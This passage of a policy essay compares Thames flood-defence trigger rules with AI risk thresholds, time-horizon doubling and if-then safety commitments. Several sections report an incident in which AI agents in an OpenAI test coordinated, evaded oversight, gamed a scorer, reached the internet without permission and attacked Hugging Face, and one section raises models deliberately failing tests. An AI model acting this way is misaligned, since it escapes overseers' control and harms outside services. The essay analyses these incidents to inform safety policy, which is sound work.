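Planners disagree more about whether to state probabilities at all. At a seminar reported in *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (Maven's Notebook), Thomas Holzer suggested treating the timing of each measure statistically, because a probability would convey urgency. Marjolijn Haasnoot, an environmental scientist at the Dutch research institute Deltares, replied that this would require probabilities for the climate scenarios themselves. Those probabilities depend partly on governments' decisions about emissions, which nobody can estimate from past frequencies.

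Haasnoot is right that such a number would be fragile. But a planner who builds for 1 metre and not for 2 has still judged how likely 2 metres is, and others will find that judgement harder to challenge if it is unstated. Lempert and colleagues suggest trying to agree on what to do, which is often easier than agreeing on the facts. That works well if the same first step is sensible in every scenario, but less well if preparing for one scenario costs more than preparing for another and somebody has to pay the difference.

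### Adaptive pathways

Haasnoot and her colleagues published Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, the best-known method for planning in steps, in 2013. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* that the method began with a practical problem in the Netherlands. Officials had based their plans on one set of climate scenarios, and had to revise the plans and the regulations when scientists issued a new set.

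The method therefore starts from the defences. Planners decide what they want to protect and how well. For each measure, they find the condition under which it no longer provides that protection, called its adaptation tipping point. They then list what could replace the measure at that point and draw the alternatives as a map like a metro plan, with stations marking where they can switch from one measure to another.

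Suppose a dike works until the sea has risen 0.5 metres. If the sea rises 10 millimetres a year, the dike will last 50 years, and at 20 millimetres a year it will last 25. A new climate scenario changes these dates, but not the 0.5-metre tipping point or the map.

Planners use the map to choose early measures that would be useful in most futures and do not block later ones. They also decide what to monitor so they know when to start the next measure. In the Netherlands, an expert "signal group" looks each year for evidence that the climate is changing faster than expected, and the government reassesses the whole plan every six years.

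The map can also show that a place is running out of options. Planners in Cebu, a Philippine city short of water, considered new dams, better weirs and more wells. They found that the city would need many of these by 2040 even with modest climate change, and could need all of them before the end of the decade if the change was severe. The order hardly mattered, so they began with the options that supplied the most water for the money.

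Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 papers. At the seminar, Haasnoot estimated that about 70% contained a case study and that about 40% of those had informed real policy, which is about 28% of the total. Planners find the method usable, but it is harder to show that it leads to better decisions, because most of the large decisions scheduled with it are still decades away. Officials may also simplify it too much. The Dutch plan mostly shows one preferred path for each region, although Haasnoot would ideally show several, with the points for switching between them.

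### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has one of the oldest plans of this kind. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in the east of the city, closes when a storm tide approaches. The river walls upstream only need to hold back ordinary high tides, but those downstream have to be higher because the barrier doesn't protect them from storm tides.

The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) proposes spending £1.5 billion in the first 25 years, £1.8 billion in the next 15, and £6 billion to £7 billion on a major change to the flood defence system by 2070. It rejects building one very large defence immediately, because that would be expensive, would damage the Thames estuary, and might turn out to be a "white elephant" if the sea rose slowly.

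It left four options open for that change, and they run into different limits:

- **Improving the existing barrier.** Engineers can rotate the gates beyond their normal position to hold back slightly higher storm tides, and later rebuild them higher. The barrier still cannot close too often without becoming unreliable.
- **Storing flood water** on four areas of marsh. This lowers storm tides and prolongs the barrier's life, but the barrier eventually needs an upgrade anyway.
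- **Building a new barrier downstream.** It could hold back higher storm tides, but with one set of gates it also has a limit on closures.
- **Building a barrier with locks** and a second set of gates. It could close as often as necessary, because one set of gates can work while the other is under repair and ships can use the locks.

Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds. The downstream walls must be raised before the 1-in-1,000 storm tide at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, exceeds 5.24 metres above Ordnance Datum, the zero point for heights on British maps. The barrier must be upgraded or replaced before that tide exceeds 6.5 metres. For the upstream walls, the limit is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Higher walls let the agency leave the gates open on more tides.

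The closure limit shows how much judgement goes into a threshold. An early version of the plan allowed 70 closures a year. The later limit of 50 leaves more time for maintenance but brings forward the date when the walls must be raised.

The agency monitors ten indicators, including mean sea level, storm tides, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of closures, the amount of property at risk and public attitudes to flooding. It checks them every five years and revises the plan at least every ten years.

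The planners also tested their options against extremes. They started with a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 and added a 4.2-metre scenario after a scientific conference in 2005, according to REF's *Assessing the effect of climate change on the flood risk to London*, a case study of the university research behind the plan. They drew their options from combinations of measures worked out using both scenarios, so the 4.2-metre scenario was useful even though nobody built for it.

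### The trigger rule

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes how the planners decide when to start replacing a flood defence. They take the water level at which the defence no longer meets its standard, estimate how fast the water is rising, and work out how long the replacement will take to plan and build.

This gives the same rule as for the river town that needed ten hours to evacuate, with years in place of hours:

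trigger = limit − (rate × lead time)

Suppose a sea defence stops meeting its standard once the sea has risen 1.0 metre, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 10 millimetres a year, it will rise 0.30 metres during the work, so the work must start by the time the rise reaches 0.70 metres. At 20 millimetres a year, it will rise 0.60 metres during the work, which must then start by 0.40 metres.

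The date changes even more. If the sea has already risen 0.30 metres, work has to start in 40 years at the slower rate but in only 5 at the faster rate, because faster rise lowers the trigger and also means the sea reaches it sooner.

The rule assumes a constant rate, and Ramsbottom and Reeder warn that the rise is unlikely to be linear. Suppose that the sea is rising 10 millimetres a year when work starts, and that the rate increases by 0.2 millimetres each year. Over 30 years the rise is

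(10 × 30) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 30²) = 390 millimetres

so work must start at 0.61 metres. A planner who used the constant rate and started at 0.70 would see the sea reach the limit after about 24 years, six years before the new defence was ready.

This is a realistic concern for London. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, reports that the sea at Southend rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The sea had risen about 0.10 metres of that by 2018, so reaching the planned level would take an average of nearly 13 millimetres a year over the remaining 82 years.

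The trigger for a 30-year project would sit 11 centimetres below the limit at the recent measured rate of rise, and 38 centimetres below it at the average rate the projection implies. Because of this difference, planners set dates using the projections and check those projections against measurements, rather than simply extending the measured trend.

Uncertainty also lowers the trigger. Ramsbottom and Reeder plot a range around the expected rise in water level and set the decision early enough to allow for the fastest rise in that range. A shorter lead time raises the trigger. If designers did enough work in advance to cut ten years from the 30-year project, the trigger for water rising at 20 millimetres a year would go up from 0.40 to 0.60 metres, and the town could wait longer for evidence at the same risk.

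### What the reviews changed

The Environment Agency published its first full revision of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2023. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main changes, and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current deadlines.

| Measure | Threshold | Deadline in 2012 | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls by 0.3 to 0.6 m | 5.24 m storm tide at Southend | 2040 | 2040 |
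| Raise upstream walls by 0.5 m | 50 closures a year | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future of the barrier | Must leave time to build by 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 m | 6.5 m storm tide at the barrier | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls by another 0.5 m | 50 closures a year | 2100 | 2090 |
| Barrier with locks | Higher upstream walls no longer acceptable | After 2135 | 2120 |

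The required heights have not changed, but the dates for reaching them have. The monitoring review had suggested that the upstream walls would need raising sooner, because the agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting level for ordinary spring tides. Downstream, a better estimate of today's storm tides was lower than the old one, which offset some of the faster sea-level rise.

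The barrier decision moved earlier for a different reason. The new system still has to be working by 2070, but the agency now allows 30 years for planning and construction instead of 20. The limit is unchanged, but if the sea rises 13 millimetres a year, the ten extra years of lead time lower the trigger by 13 centimetres.

In 2012 the agency favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had become so similar that it kept all of them open, and it now lists seven versions. If it had committed in 2012, it would have chosen based on a difference that later largely disappeared. But to keep the options open, the agency has to secure land for every site it might use, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

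Waiting has also saved a lot of money. The agency now expects the barrier to last until 2070, 40 years longer than people first thought, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*. At 3% interest, paying £6 billion in 40 years is equivalent to paying about £1.8 billion now.

In *Before the flood*, a newspaper article reposted by e-mc2.gr, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that the existing barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953. At that pace, a decision in 2040 would produce a working barrier in 2071, a year late. The comparison is a little unfair, since those 31 years include the time spent deciding what to build, and the agency is already comparing designs. But Cloke is right that the schedule has little slack, and a five-year planning dispute would exceed it.

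### Telling a signal from natural variation

The 2021 review found no statistically significant increase in barrier closures. In most years the barrier had closed no more than five times, but in the winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times, about a quarter of all its closures up to 2021. If the threshold had been 50 closures in a single year, that winter alone would have triggered a major construction programme. The plan uses an average, which avoids that false alarm but takes longer to show a real change.

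River flows are just as hard to interpret. The agency found that 93% of the flows it analysed over 30 years had increased, but it could not tell whether this was a lasting change or chance. Weirs and changes in land use have also affected some of the rivers.

A simple calculation shows how long the wait can be. Suppose that the annual average sea level varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 30 millimetres, independently from year to year. The standard error of a trend measured over n years is then roughly

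30 × √(12 / n³)

The uncertainty in the measured rate of sea-level rise is 3.3 millimetres a year after 10 years of data and 1.2 after 20. If the rate doubled from 3.6 to 7.2 millimetres a year, planners could easily miss the change with 10 years of data. Twenty years of data would show it clearly, but by then two thirds of a 30-year lead time would have passed.

Averaging over longer periods doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the signal more reliable only by delaying it. Ramsbottom and Reeder therefore advise planners to stay in close contact with the scientists who make the projections, since a change may not show up in local measurements until it is too late to respond. A glacier in Antarctica may start to retreat well before the gauge at Southend shows any change. Acting on such early evidence brings more false alarms, so it suits inexpensive steps, such as design work and reserving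 land, better than construction.

### Triggers that nobody acts on

London's first major threshold is not due until about 2040, so nobody knows whether the authorities will keep to the plan when it becomes expensive. Experience with other limits is mixed. European Union members agreed to keep budget deficits below 3% of GDP and to accept a procedure with escalating penalties if they did not. France and Germany both broke the limit, and in November 2003 the finance ministers put the procedure on hold. The breaches were clear, but the ministers who had to enforce the rule included those of France and Germany.

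Monitoring without an agreed trigger can fail too. Researchers recorded the decline of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, for more than a decade. In July 2009, the government approved an attempt to breed it in captivity. A team arrived in August but found only one bat, which it failed to catch, and the species is now extinct.

The Netherlands has had more success with a modest rule. Each year since 1990, its government has compared the position of the coast with a fixed reference line and added sand where the coast has retreated too far. Adding sand is routine and fairly cheap, and the body that measures the coast also has the budget to do it.

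These conditions hold only partly on the Thames. The Environment Agency maintains 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length, and the rest belong to other organisations and landowners. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Elsewhere in the estuary, it has no express power to force owners to do the work. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* reports that the plan's advisory group has asked ministers to give the plan legal force in local planning and to find long-term funding.

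## Setting thresholds for AI: what to measure, at what level, and how early

The Thames plan depends on water levels that anyone can read off a gauge. AI has no such gauge, so people setting a threshold first have to choose what to measure. They can measure the computing power used to train a model, test what the model can do, estimate the risk it poses, or count past incidents.

### Compute, capability, risk and incidents

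*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the first three of these quantities and concludes that those closer to the actual harm are harder to measure.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to use, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 set its threshold at 10^26. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

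A compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train will take 10^25 after about 3.3 years. Developers can also add abilities cheaply after the main training run. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from the University of California, Berkeley, warns that intolerable risks do not always require a large training run, because people can fine-tune open models at falling cost. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. In the Hugging Face breach, agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

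A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through the production of a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think this should be the main trigger for safety measures at present, because tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. But how dangerous an ability is depends on who can access the model and how well society defends itself, so a threshold based on ability alone may be too strict.

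It may also be too lax. A developer that puts little effort into a test will get a reassuringly low score without cheating. Raman and colleagues point out that testing one model at a time can miss what several models can do together. A test of a single agent would have revealed little about the 700 agents that shared their discoveries while breaking into Hugging Face.

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A major advantage is that the risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of control can be measured in the same unit, so a company can spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most. But the estimates are unreliable, and companies that assess their own risk benefit from low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require outside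 assessors, or have a different assessor estimate each step of an attack.

Splitting the work makes it harder to aim for a convenient total, but it doesn't remove a shared bias. If five assessors each shade their own step down by 20%, the estimate for the whole attack falls by two thirds:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

A company can also lower its apparent risk by dividing it into more categories. US regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is roughly the same total. An AI company that applied one limit separately to each of ten kinds of cyberattack would accept ten times as much risk as one that applied it to cyberattacks as a whole.

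The choice of baseline also matters, because small increases in risk compound. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth release could be 2.6 times as risky as the model the company started with. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. They object particularly to comparing one open model with the previous one, since nobody can withdraw either after release.

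Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which capabilities would push risk above that level and using those capabilities as the working thresholds. This order seems right because it makes people state what they are trying to prevent. But estimating the risk from a capability requires a decision tree like those described earlier, and a capability threshold can't be set precisely with a tree that may be wrong by a factor of nine. This is why they want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them.

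A threshold based on incidents doesn't require a theory about what might happen, but one like the AI Kill Switch Act's death toll is met only after the harm has happened. A threshold based on smaller incidents would leave more time to act, but the number reported would depend on how closely each company monitors its agents, so a careful company would report more incidents than a careless one.

A rate per test run is fairer than a count, but low rates take many runs to establish. A developer that sees no unauthorised action in 100 runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, because

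0.99^300 ≈ 5%

and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Incidents are therefore more useful for correcting the other measurements than as the only threshold. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small harms for this reason.

### Risk levels in nuclear power and aviation

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries mostly choose an acceptable level of risk in one of three ways. They look at the risks people already accept, such as driving; weigh the costs against the benefits; or copy another industry, as most seem to have done.

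The table combines figures from their paper with some from *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of safety-critical industries for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Damage to the core of a US nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large release of radioactivity from a US reactor | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
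| Death of a member of the public from a UK nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Failure that prevents a US aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour |

The two American nuclear limits allow core damage to be 100 times as likely as a large release because other barriers, such as the containment building, stand between the reactor and the public. If a plant just meets both limits, those barriers can fail in no more than one in 100 core accidents. An AI developer might similarly accept a higher risk of agents escaping from a test if it had good evidence that the next barrier would hold. OpenAI had little such evidence after the Hugging Face breach.

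An operator whose risk falls between the two British limits has to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule prevents the operator from stopping once the risk is just under the upper limit, though critics find it vague.

These numbers mean little without their units. If a country has 100 reactors that just meet the limit for core damage, it should expect about one such accident a century. A fleet of aircraft that flies 50 million hours a year would have one disastrous failure every 20 years. Now suppose that an AI company starts a million agent runs a day and adopts aviation's figure of one in a billion, per run. It would have a disaster every

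1,000,000,000 / (1,000,000 × 365) ≈ 2.7 years

The company could quote one of the strictest limits in engineering and still be extremely dangerous.

There is also no generally agreed level of acceptable risk that AI regulators could borrow. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable levels from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold range, depending on the industry and country. Some of the variation reflects how much society gains from each activity. Maritime regulators tried to account for these gains by taking the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation and applying it to ships, using company revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery can help people who never pay for it.

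Behrens and Özcan draw a more useful lesson about who sets the level of acceptable risk. In the industries they studied, governments set it and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI companies have mostly set their own, and their limits differ. In late 2024, for example, Anthropic's policy would have halted development of a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, while OpenAI's would have halted only its release.

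Other industries also tended to get their rules late. The United States passed a dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that by June 2025 AI models had begun to approach the limits companies had set for themselves.

### Safety margins and tripwires

Raman and colleagues want regulators to set "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than wait for a well-founded number. The thresholds should be low enough to allow for errors in the tests, and a developer should act on a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe". If the developer plans to publish a model's weights, it might set the limit halfway to the ability of a human expert, because it can't withdraw the weights later and users can easily remove the safeguards.

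Whether halfway is early enough depends on the speed of progress. If the ability doubles every four months, models will go from half the limit to the limit in four months. That is enough time to cancel a release but probably not to build stronger security, so stating the margin in months is more informative.

Raman and colleagues also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of the range of uncertainty instead of the average, which can change the decision. In a hypothetical study, 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory exercise without AI and 32% complete it with AI, an increase of 12 percentage points against a threshold of 15. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 24 points, so the model passes on the average but fails on the upper end. If the developer repeats the study with 2,000 people in each group and gets the same result,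 the interval shrinks to between 9 and just under 15 points, and the model passes on both.

Testing the upper end rather than the average gives the developer a reason to run a better study instead of letting it benefit from a poor one. But a study with 4,000 participants would be expensive and slow. "Substantial" also needs a better definition, because Raman and colleagues define it only as greater than detectable, and what a study can detect depends on its size.

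Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, instead starts from the damage an ability could cause. A tripwire is an ability that a model must not have unless certain safety measures are in place. Karnofsky looked for abilities that, without those measures, could create a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" chance of one costing more than $10 billion. If those words meant 1% and 10%, both standards would imply an expected loss of $1 billion.

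He proposes six AI capabilities as tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on making one, and helping a state with moderate resources develop far more destructive ones. Two concern hacking: raising such a state's abilities to the level of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software vulnerabilities. The other two are making persuasion much more cost-effective and automating AI research.

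The evidence for these thresholds is uneven. For weapons, Karnofsky points to the trillions of dollars in output that the world lost to COVID-19. For hacking, he admits the case is weaker. The closest precedent is the 2017 NotPetya attack, which did about $10 billion of damage. The reasoning about AI research is more speculative. A leading company has at most a few hundred top researchers on its main team, and a model that could replace them might be like hiring hundreds of thousands more. Progress could then be too fast for any other precaution to keep up. He leaves out fraud because banks would probably improve their defences after the early cases.

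Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he has a stake in how strict the rules are. His criteria are public enough for others to check.

His list has no tripwire for agents that coordinate with each other and evade oversight, although he mentions one as a possible addition. Those abilities turned a flawed test into the Hugging Face breach. A board that adopted his six tripwires today should probably add one for these abilities.

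For each tripwire, Karnofsky describes the hardest test that an evaluator could realistically run, such as having a model coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Evaluators can then design simpler tests of skills that the hard test requires. A model that fails these simpler tests is probably far from the tripwire. If it passes, it may or may not be close, but it is time to prepare the harder test and the safety measures. In flood-planning terms, the tripwire is the threshold and the simpler test can act as a trigger.

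### A trigger for something that doubles

The trigger rule for a river or a sea wall subtracts the rise expected during the lead time. Some AI abilities have grown by doubling instead, so the rule has to divide:

trigger = threshold × 2^(−lead time / doubling time)

If an ability doubles every four months and a measure takes twelve months to put in place, it will double three times while people prepare. They therefore have to start when the ability is at one eighth of the threshold.

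The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A threshold of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, is a plausible point to worry about agents that can carry out long projects alone, though nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous there.

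The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 was about 7 months, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are around 4 months. The table gives the time horizon at which work has to start.

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
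|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 hours | 95 hours | 79 hours |
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 39 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours | 9 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 33 minutes |

A law that takes two years to pass and implement would need a trigger so low that few people would see any danger when a model reached it.

The measurement also has an upper limit, since METR stated in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", and in June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A model has therefore already passed the 9-hour trigger for a measure that takes a year, and METR's current tasks cannot reliably show whether a model has reached 20 or 49 hours.

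Going from 16 hours to 160 takes about 3.3 doublings, or 23, 13 or 10 months at the three speeds. If the Mythos model was exactly at 16 hours when METR tested it in March 2026, models would reach 160 hours in early 2028 at the slowest speed, around April 2027 at the middle speed and around January 2027 at the fastest. At either of the faster speeds, work on a measure that takes a year to put in place should have begun by April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach. The dates would be earlier if the model was already above 16 hours, and later if progress has slowed since.

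Extending the measurement to longer tasks is slow. To time people on 160-hour tasks, METR would have to pay each of them for a month. Fifty tasks with three people each would take 150 months of skilled work, or more than 12 years of one person's time. People can work in parallel, but recruiting them and checking the tasks also takes time, so the measurement has to be planned in advance.

### What carries over from sea-level planning

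The most useful lesson AI planners can take from the Thames is to work backwards from each measure to the date when work on it must begin. This requires estimating how long the measure will take, which is often easier than forecasting AI progress. Engineers know roughly how long it takes to rebuild a test environment, and legislators know how long it takes to write a rule.

The Thames planners monitor ten indicators because no single one would reveal every kind of change, and the same approach also applies to AI. A regulator could watch time horizons, the rate of unauthorised actions in tests, results from tests of hacking and biology, and how long companies take to notice an escape. If time horizons exceed what the tests can measure, the other indicators still provide some information.

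Staged measures, as in an adaptive pathway, also make sense. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a company must run more tests or notify a regulator after crossing a lower limit, and must stop the work after crossing a higher one.

AI has to be checked far more often, however. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years, and in that time an ability that doubles every four months would double 15 times, growing more than 32,000-fold. The safety policies that Behrens and Özcan reviewed in 2024 called for new tests when a model's effective training compute had grown between two and six times, and some also required tests every three months. A model can cross the trigger the day after a test, so even a three-month wait for the next one adds to the lead time. If the measure takes a year to put in place and tests are three months apart, the trigger for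 an ability that doubles every four months falls from 20 hours to 12.

A more basic difficulty is that AI has no measure comparable to sea level. Competent surveyors will agree on the height of the water at Southend to within a few centimetres, and that height determines whether it comes over the wall. A time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose, and it is only indirectly connected to harm. A model with a long time horizon on software tasks could be harmless, and a model with a short one could still be very good at a single dangerous task.

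Unlike the sea, a model can also react to being measured. The agents in OpenAI's test worked out how a scorer might judge them so that they could pass. A model that had learned to avoid restrictions could use the same understanding to fail on purpose, and its low score would falsely reassure evaluators. There is no evidence that the agents in the breach did this, but evaluators can no longer assume that a model won't work out what a test is for. They can compare results from disguised and obvious tests, or check scores against how the model behaves in ordinary use.

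Finally, the Environment Agency reads its own gauges, whereas most data about advanced AI belongs to the developers, who lose money if the measurements are too high. The investigators of the breach could report how many agents took part in the attack, but OpenAI kept the total number it had launched confidential. Behrens and Özcan note that government institutes can test a model only if the developer volunteers access. A trigger that relied on tests of public models would also have missed the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

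This last obstacle is the easiest to remove, because a law can require access. No law can supply a natural unit of AI capability.

### Who could agree on the ranges

Sea-level planners can argue about whether to build for 1 metre or 2 because the IPCC supplies ranges they all recognise. The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, but this report's expert writers had full discretion over its content. That discretion lets them be frank but also makes the report easier for governments to ignore.

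In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a body with a more formal mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and it is supposed to produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. Publishing ranges for the speed of AI progress and leaving governments to choose the thresholds would fit that mandate.

The most detailed set of numbers so far comes from the Delphi survey of 272 experts. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause between 2025 and 2030, according to MIT FutureTech. The highest level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, and political outcomes such as a total surveillance state.

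In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe in that period if organisations carry on as they are. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest chance, 21.5%. Even with cost-effective safety measures, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, observes that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance over five years intolerable. The nuclear limits certainly would. The 21.5% estimate for AI over five years is about 4.7% a year, which is 470 times the 0.01% annual chance of a large release in a country with 100 reactors at the American limit.

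The comparison shows how worried the experts are, but their estimates don't come from counting failures, as a nuclear engineer's can. The study describes the averages as beliefs and warns that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The definitions also leave a gap between the second-highest level, which ends at losses of $10 billion, and the highest, which begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion disaster fits neither.

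The results are also hard to combine. If the 24 risks were independent, 18 of them at 10% and six at 5% would give a chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 of

1 − (0.9^18 × 0.95^6) ≈ 89%

It is unlikely that most of the experts expect that. The risks overlap heavily, since a cyberattack by a dangerous AI could count under several headings. People may also hesitate to give a frightening possibility less than 5 points out of 100. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

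The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This range makes the experts seem more united than they are, because it reflects uncertainty about their average answer rather than the spread of individual answers. If 100 experts had answered that question, an interval this wide would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Many answers would then be close to zero and some would be above 50%.

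Other surveys show similarly large disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned experts' estimate of existential risk was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which the Delphi study cites, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

Setting a trigger requires a range for the doubling time and another for the lead time. Both are much easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe, on which experts are unlikely to agree soon. Forecasts about AI can also be checked sooner than forecasts about ice sheets. Twice a year, a panel could ask its members to predict the results of particular tests six months ahead, score the predictions, and give more weight to members who did well, as Cooke's method did for glaciologists. A good record at predicting test scores would be directly relevant to estimating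 how quickly a model will get from 20 hours to 160, though it would not prove that someone can foresee a catastrophe.

### Choosing a trigger without agreed probabilities

Several proposals for AI already borrow from methods for planning under deep uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on growth that a regulator would revise as evidence comes in. Raman and colleagues want conservative thresholds that can change as tests and safeguards improve. Karnofsky wants companies to commit to rough tripwires now and refine them later, because thorough research could take years.

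A planner can also test each possible trigger against each possible speed of progress. The next table does this for the 160-hour threshold and a measure that takes a year. It shows how early or late the measure would be ready if the planner chose the trigger in the left-hand column and progress then went at the speed in the top row.

| Work starts at | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
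|---|---|---|---|
| 49 hours | On time | 5 months late | 7 months late |
| 20 hours | 9 months early | On time | 3 months late |
| 9 hours | 17 months early | 4 months early | On time |

Readers can use this table without estimating how likely each speed is, but they need to judge how harmful delay is compared with unnecessary precaution. One common rule is to choose the option whose worst mistake is the least serious. If a month's delay does as much harm as a month of unnecessary precaution, this rule gives 49 hours. If delay is more than about 1.3 times as harmful, it gives 20 hours, and above about 5 times, it gives 9 hours.

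Like any rule based on the worst case, this one has a weakness in that someone can change the answer by adding an extreme future to the table. A planner who included a doubling time of one month would get a much lower trigger. So the range of speeds has to come from people with no stake in the result, which is a good reason to have a scientific panel set it.

The answer also depends on the measure. Isolating test environments a few months earlier than necessary does little harm, while doing it late could allow another breach, so the earliest trigger is reasonable. Halting all development too early or too late could be an enormous mistake, and the table gives much less guidance there.

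Shortening the lead time helps however fast AI progresses. If better preparation cuts a measure's lead time from twelve months to six, and people recalculate the triggers to match, every error in the table is halved.

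## Attaching containment measures and legal duties to thresholds

A threshold has no effect until somebody promises to act on it. AI companies began publishing such promises in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found the same pattern in every policy it studied. Each company names abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, and tests whether its models are approaching them. It promises that if they are, it will guard the model's weights more closely and add safeguards before release. California now requires the largest developers to keep promises of this kind, and bills in Congress would let an official order a shutdown.

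### What a commitment has to state

A usable if-then commitment specifies which reading triggers it, who declares that it has occurred, what measure follows, by when, who pays, and what has to be true before the measure ends. If any of these is missing, people will argue about it during the emergency.

A company could promise to stop every run of a model within an hour if one of its agents reaches the internet without permission. The engineer on duty could declare the breach without asking a manager. The company would tell a regulator within 24 hours and bear the loss from the pause. It would restart only after an outside reviewer confirmed that the route was closed and that the model had not learned to look for another. At OpenAI, this commitment would have applied by 26 May 2026, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. By then, some agents had got online and an internal team had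 seen part of what they were doing.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes response plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. But when a monitoring tool raised an alert in June, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A rule that stopped the test at a fixed reading would take that decision away from them, but it would also cause more false alarms.

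The condition for ending a measure is easy to neglect. In July, agents brought down OpenAI's package service, and OpenAI resumed testing once it had repaired the service. But the model still had the habits that had led its agents to attack the service, and the agents reached the internet the next day. This was a small version of the mistake Gruetzemacher warns about, lifting containment before removing the threat.

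### A ladder from reporting to shutdown

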